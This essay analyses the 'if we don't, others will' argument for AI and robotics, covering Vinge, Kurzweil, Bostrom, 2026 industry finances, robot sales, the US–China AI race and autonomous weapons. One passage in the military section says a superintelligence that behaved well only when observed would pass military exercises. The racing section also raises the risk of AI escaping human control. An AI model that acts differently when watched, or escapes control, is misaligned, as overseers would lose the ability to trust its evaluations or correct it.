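# "If we don't, others will": commercial, military and medical arguments for continuing AI and robotics

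## What the argument claims

"If we don't, others will" is an argument for continuing artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics despite ethical objections. People who build or fund the work tell their critics that profit, military need and medicine will drive it forward no matter who abstains. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, gave an early version at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is too compelling for prohibition to work. A law or custom against such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

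Vinge was thinking mainly of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He drew on I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never come, because minds might not run on computers or because hardware might stop improving. But he wrote that if it could happen, it would, even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. If he was right, relinquishment (deliberately giving up a technology as too dangerous, which the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000) would change only who holds the technology and would not remove the danger.

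Vinge's list of advantages leaves out medicine, but he discussed medical uses as part of "Intelligence Amplification", which he described alongside AI and in which people and computers work ever more closely together. His lightly revised text of the same year, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), pointed to artificial limbs and direct links into the brain. He saw direct commercial applications for artificial limbs and a near-term chance to connect nerves to silicon. He thought that even a brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to work through menus. He counted both technologies as steps towards superhuman intelligence, which makes them an early case of treatment leading to enhancement, the use of medical or machine technology to raise healthy people's abilities instead of treating illness. Much of the present dispute concerns frontier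 AI, the most capable AI models at a given time.

### Four claims under one slogan

People who make this argument usually combine four claims without distinguishing them. The incentive claim is a prediction that commercial, military and medical rewards will keep AI and robotics advancing despite objections. The futility claim is a prediction that restraint by one person, company or country will not stop or much delay the technology. The replacement defence is that taking part is not wrong, because if we don't, others will. The lesser-evil defence is the stronger claim that taking part is right, because whoever would otherwise do it would do it worse.

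An invented case shows how much these claims differ. A company that makes military drones offers an engineer a job writing software that lets a drone pick out and attack targets without a human approving each strike. She dislikes such weapons, but a friend at the company tells her that somebody is going to build this one anyway.

The incentive claim is true if several armies have the money ready and will want autonomous drones for decades. Even then, the futility claim may be false of a particular engineer. She may be one of a handful of people who can make the targeting software work, and without her the whole field may lose four years. In that case she is pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on what she does.

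If the company has forty other equally skilled applicants, the drone will fly on the same day, with the same software, whether or not she signs, so the futility claim is true. She can still think it wrong to write the software, because she would be helping to build a machine that kills people no human decided to kill. The other applicants do not change what she would be doing. If she is right, the replacement defence fails even though its factual claims are correct.

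Or perhaps she is mistaken, and nobody does wrong by taking a job that someone else would do in the same way. She may then accept, but it doesn't follow that she should. The lesser-evil defence applies only if her replacement would do worse, for example by skipping the tests that keep the drone from firing on ambulances, and if she would have enough authority in the job to insist on those tests. If the next applicant is as careful as she is, the lesser-evil defence fails, but the replacement defence may still hold.

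A forecast that a technology will be developed does not show that it is permissible for someone to develop it, because the forecast could come true even if everyone who worked on the technology were acting wrongly. That conclusion requires a further premise about what makes an act wrong.

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* sets out the replacement defence step by step. A critic objects to a consequence of someone's action. If that person holds back, someone else will act and the same consequence will follow. Therefore the critic has no point in objecting. This conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes to the outcome. Some moral theories do judge acts by their consequences alone, but speakers who rely on one seldom say so. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), an economics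 paper, calls the defence the "replacement excuse" and studies whether people use it to justify narrowly self-interested actions. The word "excuse" is a little loaded, since an engineer with nothing to gain could give the same reason.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) states the lesser-evil defence fairly explicitly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper argues that developers with more benign intentions should not hold back too much, so that their systems can at least counterbalance those of purely commercial and "para-governmental" organisations. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2015 email, saying that if AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first.

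Elon Musk's reported reason sounds similar but is weaker. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, repeats his remark that as long as someone is going to build AGI, he might as well try to be first. This is a replacement defence, and a reader has to supply the claim that he would do it better. Vinge left a little room for the lesser-evil defence. He thought that people could not prevent superhuman intelligence but could influence its starting conditions, and so perhaps how hostile the result would be, though he added that it might not be clear which way to push.

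Political debate quickly confuses the forecast with the judgement. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 on the oversight of AI. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in development but said he did not think it would happen, since everybody was in a gold rush. In Leach's reading, industry witnesses concluded from the unavoidability of AI that laws to limit its spread are neither possible nor desirable. The claim that such laws are impossible is part of the forecast, but the claim that they are undesirable is a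 value judgement, which the unavoidability of AI does not support. Dally's evidence also concerned software already in circulation, so it is rather weak evidence about models that nobody has trained yet.

Even the forecast is disputed. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divides the debate between "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, and sceptics, who doubt that AI can or will meet such expectations. Fisher thinks the two sides disagree less about the technology than about philosophy and history: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what path technical development usually takes. He also observes that belief in the transformation creates competitive pressure to move first. People who accept the incentive claim and hurry because of it therefore help make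 it true.

### Individuals, companies and states

The "we" in the slogan may be one person, a company or a state, and the argument is not equally strong for all three.

The futility claim is usually easy for an individual to believe, because an employer can fill most posts on a large project several times over. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, who was much harder to replace. His research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT. After leaving Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, *Fortune*). Hinton had few substitutes in the 1970s and 1980s, when he persevered with neural networks although the industry had largely abandoned them. But he did have some, including the two colleagues with whom he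 shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

Hinton himself seems not to have relied much on the excuse. In an interview for *The Spectator* that same week, Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked him whether he regretted his life's work. Hinton said that he did not really have regrets and mentioned "the standard excuse", but immediately moved on to a different reason. He said that working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time" because, until very recently, the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. This defence rests on what he knew at the time, and would work equally well if nobody else had been studying neural networks.

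He kept to it afterwards. In CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he says that he has no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time was wrong, and that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he wishes he had worried sooner about the threat to human existence. He had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off.

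Individuals also have motives unrelated to defence. Ethics Unwrapped mentions prestige, money and the fear that a rival will publish first. It describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. When asked how he could keep helping to build it, he answered that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. His answer is good evidence for the claim about incentives, though he did not offer it as a justification.

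A company at the frontier has fewer possible replacements than an engineer has, so its withdrawal would make more difference, but it also stands to lose more. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had possessed chatbots for quite a long time and had responsibly held them back, which a company can do only while it leads. Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, he said, Google had "no choice" but to release its own. Hinton also reported a company's version of the futility claim from his former student Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who was worried about the dangers but did not think that OpenAI would solve them by stopping its research. By September 2026 the largest rivals in AI were publicly calling for restraint, but Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that their competing incentives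 could make a slowdown unlikely.

Unlike engineers and companies, a state can bind every developer on its territory by law, so for a state the futility claim depends on what happens abroad. Tony Blair made this kind of argument about the British arms trade in July 2002. Butterflies and Wheels quotes *The Mirror* as reporting that he said Britain could stop its defence industry if it wanted to, but someone else would then supply the arms.

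In arguments about AI, the "others" are usually China. Hinton saw no chance of a pause, because China would not pause if the West did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the fullest version of the national argument, though it opposes it. Proponents argue that a country should speed up its own work on AGI and try to slow down its competitors', because whoever gets there first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On this view, a country that holds back risks far more than a company would. The argument also depends on what a few governments are actually doing. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if China is not planning to build AGI rapidly, other countries have no urgent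 need to race. American states feel a milder version of this pressure because they compete for AI companies' jobs and taxes, and Ethics Unwrapped notes that they more often do so by removing regulations than by adding them.

Much confusion comes from switching between what is true of the world, a country and a person. Leach notices that witnesses at the Senate hearings described AI as inevitable and also as so fragile that anything beyond very permissive rules might stall it. These claims contradict each other if both are about AI in general, but they can both be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide and easy for one country to drive abroad. The engineer with the drone offer might make a similar switch if she accepts because China will not stop. That gives her government a reason to want the drone, but doesn't yet give her a reason to build it herself when forty other people have applied for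 the job.

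## The commercial case

The engineer's friend expects somebody to build the drone because somebody will pay for it, and most versions of the slogan rest on a similar expectation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded companies making text- and speech-recognition software, explained why he held it. He predicted that machines would match and then pass human intelligence "as the result of millions of small advances", each of which would make economic sense by itself. On this account, superintelligence can arrive without anybody deciding to build it, as long as companies keep selling products that are a little better than last year's.

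### How each improvement pays for the next

Kurzweil's best evidence came from his own speech-recognition company. Whenever it produced slightly more intelligent software, he wrote, customers valued the new version more and sales rose. The previous version then sold for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and he said of the version before that, "we couldn't even give those away". The three main competitors that survived remained very close in the intelligence of their software. A few companies, such as Speech Systems, failed to keep up and went out of business.

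Each improvement therefore brought in money that could pay for the next, while a company that did not improve its products had almost nothing to sell after two rounds of improvement. Kurzweil added that people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He reported that venture capital deals in high technology grew from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999.

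It is also hard to say which step towards superhuman machines should be refused. Someone who fears such machines would at some point have to object to a dictation program because it makes fewer mistakes than the last one, which sounds absurd. Kurzweil thought giving up a whole field was no more realistic. He saw nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, as where miniaturisation leads, and many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. To stop the general progression, he wrote, "we would have to repeal capitalism" along with every trace of economic competition.

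A company that abstains can lose staff and capital as well as customers. Researchers who want to work on the best systems can move to a firm that still builds them, and investors can leave faster than researchers can. Martin notes that AI shares fell in September 2026, in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

Kurzweil concluded that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". Abstaining could be that harmful and still be possible, and Kurzweil himself did not think competition ruled out every refusal. He supported "fine grained" relinquishment, and his example was a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Many critics of AI similarly want limits on particular systems, and the many-small-steps argument is much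 weaker against them than against someone who wants to end technological progress.

The argument also fits frontier AI less well than it fitted speech recognition. Kurzweil could point to tens of thousands of projects, each making a modest improvement. Now a small number of companies build the most capable models, and each has to decide when to train a new one and whether to release it. A board or a regulator can identify these large, expensive decisions in advance.

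### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, proposed a more general version, the Technological Completion Conjecture, that does not mention profit. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". He reasons that researchers will still reach a capability that nobody funds, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding will eventually make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

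Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for any amount of work to produce. Or some capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, expecting research as a whole to stop before it is complete. The commercial case gives a reason to think the condition will hold, since somebody will pay for research as long as new capabilities sell.

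The conjecture supports the futility claim much less than it first appears to. It sets no dates, so it could still be true if governments delayed superintelligence by fifty years, and that delay would matter enormously to most people now alive. For the same reason, it is also very little help in deciding whether a company should release a particular model next spring. Bostrom allows that funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner, and he says that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. He also says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

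### The money in 2026

The sums have grown considerably since Kurzweil wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports on the amended prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published on 2 November before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Costs rose faster, turning an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company still made a profit excluding share-based pay and the charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations.

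Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to buying compute, the processing power on which AI models run, under short-term commitments. This "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, so a company that wants to keep the option of stopping has to pay extra. Anthropic is mostly making long-term commitments instead. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only for a company that expects to keep growing quickly. If its managers came to think that the next model was too dangerous to build, the company would still owe the money.

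The filing also contains a milder version of Kurzweil's story about old software. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors may have forced prices down.

Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and he infers that a commercially damaging decision by the leading companies would probably affect the whole American economy. The figure is the top of the forecast, but even half of it would give a government reason to worry about the spending stopping suddenly.

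Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Quartz, reporting on his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed, adding, "He's also standing in it, collecting revenue." That gives him an obvious interest in people believing the race cannot be stopped, though he surely also knows how strong the pressure is. In the same essay he called for transparency laws and controls on chip exports, so he evidently thinks governments can change how the race is run.

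Investors can be badly wrong about the commercial prospects of technology. In January 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the growth of the 1990s had not been a bubble and that share prices should triple. Technology shares kept falling until late 2002, but companies went on improving computers and speech recognition through the slump. A crash in AI shares might delay the next generation of models by some years, but this precedent gives little reason to think it would end AI development.

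### Robots, ageing and labour shortages

Robotics is a smaller business. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, puts the world market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, slightly less than Anthropic earned in one quarter. But industrial robots are already in wide use. The number working in factories has more than doubled in seven years, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), and the federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. For robots outside factories, LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports IFR figures from a sample of 238 suppliers, not estimates for the whole industry.

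| Type of robot | Installed or sold in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | more than 600,000 | +11% |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | +57% |
| Full-size humanoids (over 140 cm) | about 7,000 | not given |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | +37% |

Nearly half of the professional service robots move goods, and others guide visitors or clean floors. The federation gives no separate figure for robots that care for old people, although the argument from ageing is most often made about care.

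That argument holds that demand for robots will last whatever people come to think of them. As a population ages, there are fewer workers and more people who need care. Wages rise, and a robot that was too expensive last year becomes worth buying even if it has not improved. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) names staff shortages as a key reason companies buy service robots and says that a growing elderly population is increasing demand for medical ones. A government that refused such machines on ethical grounds would have to find the missing nurses and factory workers elsewhere, because raising and training new ones takes decades.

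The figures for 2025 only partly support this. Installations of industrial robots fell by 19% in Japan, which has one of the oldest populations in the world, and by 8% in Germany and 11% in Italy, whose populations are also old. In South Korea they have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. Ageing may well raise demand over decades, but other factors matter more from year to year, such as whether carmakers are building new plants. In Brazil installations rose by 38% after a surge of orders from the car industry.

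China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and almost 60,000 more than its previous record. Worldwide installations also rose by about 60,000, so China accounts for nearly all of the net increase. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes the federation's president, Jane Heffner, as saying that China's success in modernising its industry is based on a national robotics strategy begun ten years ago. The country's new five-year plan again gives robots a central place. It is hard to say how many of these robots Chinese factories would have bought without the strategy, since they also face labour shortages and strong competition. But government policy creates at least some of the demand that supposedly makes robotics unstoppable, and governments can change their policies. Trade policy has a similar effect elsewhere,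 since the federation expects companies that move production back to high-wage countries to buy more robots there.

Humanoid robots are the clearest example of expectations exceeding sales. Suppliers sold about one humanoid for every 85 industrial robots. The federation says most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator, and it lists "the lack of a strong business case" among the reasons few companies have adopted them.

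### Organisations and the pace of change

Profit can also fail to advance a technology even when the product works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. They take AI's potential seriously, and two of them compared it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). But they expect regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition to slow its effects.

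They give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though they consider the cars safer than human drivers. In both cases companies are ready to sell and customers are ready to buy, but law or public opposition has held the business back, as it did with genetically modified crops in much of Europe.

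None of this required repealing capitalism. In Kurzweil's account, companies take the next step because they expect to profit from it, so licensing, liability rules or customers' refusal to buy will change which steps they take. The expectation of profit makes AI hard for any one company to resist, but it also makes AI development fairly sensitive to law. Kapoor and colleagues do not celebrate this, because they think people who defend existing institutions unconditionally obstruct useful progress. They want to know, for example, whether drug testing could safely be made faster.

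The usual reply, and a good one, is that slow adoption does not mean slow development. Kapoor and colleagues accept its main premise, that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly. A developer does not need hospitals and courts to buy its models if enough other customers do. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when, by their account, most institutions were adapting slowly. Someone like Vinge, who worried about the arrival of superhuman intelligence, would take little comfort from hospitals needing a decade to make full use of it.

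Kapoor and colleagues doubt one route to very fast development, in which AI takes over AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

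Slow adoption can still slow development by reducing the money available for it. Anthropic has to meet its commitments out of revenue or new investment, and if organisations change too slowly to buy what it expects to sell, it will have less to spend on the next model. Nolan reports that its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so slow adoption does not seem to be holding Anthropic back yet. Slow adoption matters more for humanoid robots. Sales of 7,000 machines a year will not pay for much research, and until factories find a use for the robots, their makers will depend on investors or governments to fund the next version.

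## The military case

Governments will buy machines that have no commercial market if they expect an enemy to have them. The military case for AI therefore depends much less on sales than the commercial one, and a crash in technology shares would do less to weaken it. Its supporters also go beyond a forecast. They conclude that their own country should race, and for that they need four premises:

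1. Advanced AI will give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A hostile state is able and willing to build it.
3. That state's victory would be worse than the risks of racing.
4. Racing raises our own chance of winning by enough to justify those risks.

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with "complete world domination" in mind. Mateusz quotes him in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis and divides the argument in a similar way. Mateusz observes that people usually debate only whether to race and leave the other claims as background assumptions.

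### What the racers say

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread the argument with his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Mateusz quotes him as predicting a "decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years more modern than Iraq's won the ground war in about a hundred hours. He argued that if AI could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive.

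In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre containing the equivalent of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If one country's military controlled it and no other country had anything similar, he writes, the result would resemble "a war between humans and mice". The lead might also grow, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. He argues that stopping would be futile because if one company doesn't build the technology, "others will do so nearly as fast", and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

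The official American version is milder. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI" in its armed forces to keep its military pre-eminence. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which suggests lower stakes than Aschenbrenner had in mind, since the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

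By September 2026 American officials were describing AI as a race the United States had to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). According to Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026), he added that neither the American defence budget nor the missile shield could then protect the country. President Trump said a few days later that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat. Superville and Tang (2026) quote both men in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

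All of them treat China as the hostile state. How hard China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed, and Amodei fears it most more for its technical ability and record of repression than for any known plan.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason for doubt, since a country facing conquest by drones can threaten a nuclear strike. Amodei answers that powerful AI might find ways to detect nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. A country could also succumb to propaganda and surveillance without reaching a point where a nuclear strike would make sense. Or the attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone attack.

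He admits that these possibilities may not be feasible, but concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That is sensible advice for a defence ministry, but it falls well short of showing that the advantage would be decisive. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time, because one that escapes can still destroy many cities.

Mateusz doubts that even great military superiority gives control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. Iraq is a rather poor example, because the invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks and the failure came afterwards. Mateusz also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have only stone-age tools and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. But industrialised countries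 have little to gain from conquering the island, as he more or less concedes.

His test for a decisive advantage is whether the United States could impose its values on others without doing morally unacceptable harm. A ruthless government would not need to pass that test. If AI let such a government disarm its rivals, it could rule them by terror or destroy any it could not rule. The failed American wars are therefore better evidence against the hope of spreading democracy with an AI lead than against the fear of losing to a dictatorship that has one.

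If AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, a lead of a few months might become a lead of years. But if progress has to wait for chips, factories and slow experiments, the rival may catch up before the leader has turned better software into better weapons. Mateusz thinks nobody knows enough about this feedback loop to count on it. He also points out that if both countries race for a decisive advantage and neither gets one, they could face each other much as the superpowers did in the Cold War, with more destructive weapons than they had before the race.

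### Would a rival's victory be worse than the risks?

The best reason to think so is that an AI dictatorship might be permanent. As Amodei explains, autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. A government with automated police and soldiers would no longer face that restraint. He fears that it could come to rule the whole world, and that its subjects would have no way to overthrow it.

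But Amodei also says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI, and that an AI-enabled tyranny may be the default outcome inside China. If that tyranny would arise whoever won, it isn't a reason to prevent a Chinese victory. The harm that an American victory would prevent depends on whether China would use its lead to dominate other countries, or whether the United States would use its own lead to restrain how China's government treats its citizens. A government can be brutal to its own citizens without planning to conquer other countries, so repression inside China doesn't settle the first question. On the second, Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could restrain China's government.

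It is also not obvious that a victory by democracies would be safe. Amodei lists them among the possible abusers of AI, because tools that need few operators could let a government get around the laws and customs that stop it from turning its army on citizens. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Action Plan from the Washington think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology when they already fear dependence on American cloud companies. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*, quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi as saying that the US "always assumes" others will treat it as it would treat them.

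Some invented numbers show how much depends on this comparison. Suppose that racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster in which AI escapes human control and ruins everyone, and a more careful pace carries a 10% chance. Suppose also that, without a disaster, the country wins 80% of the time by racing and 50% by being careful.

| Outcome | If the country races | If it goes carefully |
|---|---|---|
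| Disaster for everyone | 30% | 10% |
| The country wins | 56% | 45% |
| The rival wins | 14% | 45% |

If the rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster, only the country's own victories have any value, and racing is better by 56 to 45. If the rival's victory would be half as good as the country's own, racing scores 63 and care scores 67.5, so the country should be careful. Care becomes the better choice when the rival's victory is worth a little more than a third of the country's own.

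*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) quotes Bessent's phrase "there is no day after tomorrow", which equates a Chinese victory with extinction. Anyone who believes that will accept a very large risk of disaster to prevent it. An essay for Australia's Lowy Institute uses the term "suicide region" for this situation, in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The table omits the possibility that the rival may speed up in response, which could change the result.

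### Can anyone win with a system nobody controls?

The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, objects to racing because both sides lose massively if either one reaches superintelligence. He calls this a "suicide race", unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. A country gains no weapon from an AI that obeys nobody, and the result for the other side is much the same whichever country loses control.

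The objection is decisive against anyone who expects the first superintelligence to be uncontrollable, but most racers do not. Amodei calls the danger real but rejects the idea that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely control is and how much haste reduces that likelihood.

The US government already recognises a smaller version of the problem. In the Action Plan, the White House admits that developers of frontier models often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the models hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling them, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Armies have good reason to fund this work because they cannot rely on unpredictable weapons. But they may be satisfied once a system performs well in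 exercises, and a superintelligence that had learned to behave well only when observed would also pass those exercises.

Those who favor racing mainly reply that a lead would give them time for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while one two months ahead would have to rush. Amodei wants to create the lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that democracies have time to build AI more carefully. He thinks the lead could last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips, and he expects only "a slight moderation" in the pace of development.

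This is a reasonable plan, but it supports chip controls better than it supports racing. Controls widen the lead by slowing the rival, so the leader doesn't have to speed up. The lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to Superville and Tang, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He treated the lead as a reason to continue at full speed, and a government that reasons this way will never think its lead is large enough to let it slow down.

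The American lead may also be small. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A gap in test scores cannot be converted precisely into months, and American companies may have stronger models that they have not released, but the figure hardly suggests a lead of years. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down as well.

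Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to lose control of its own AI systems, so they have something to negotiate about even while they compete. In November Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but remained reluctant to add new guardrails at home. The channel does not slow either country's AI development, but it suggests that both governments see dangers in AI even for the country that leads.

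### Autonomous weapons and speed

The main military argument for a drone like the one in the engineer's job offer is speed. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or world domination. A human operator needs time to receive a picture, judge it and send back an order, and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. An autonomous drone can keep going when the link fails, and a thousand of them do not need a thousand pilots. If one army waits for human approval and the other does not, the first may lose the battle before its operators can respond, so even a government that hates such weapons has a reason to want them.

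The argument works well for shooting down incoming missiles. For decades, warships have carried guns that can do this automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react and the target is a missile rather than a person. The argument is weaker for attacks on people. A commander can often wait a few minutes before striking a building, and a mistake may kill the family inside. If both sides remove the human from the decision, neither is faster than the other, and both lose the pause in which someone might notice a false alarm.

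Amodei accepts part of the argument. He thinks drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan, though he notes that most drones in use are not yet fully autonomous. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. He therefore wants great caution and proper safeguards before any country uses fully autonomous weapons.

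Google's experience shows how the argument affects a company that had once abstained from weapons work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let its Maven contract lapse, but Palantir and other contractors continued the work. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its published principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a company blog post that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. That is a reason to help democratic governments in general, but it has little bearing on whether they need autonomous weapons or whether Google has to supply them when other companies are willing to.

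In 2026 Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon, but it prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon said that it had no intention of doing either of the prohibited things, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that present models were not reliable enough to run them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

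OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, confirming that others will do the work. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that the wording would bind the Pentagon to anything beyond existing law. Even so, Anthropic's refusal had made those limits a public issue, and OpenAI felt obliged to claim them too. Refusing the work may therefore affect the terms on which someone else does it, even if it doesn't stop the work.

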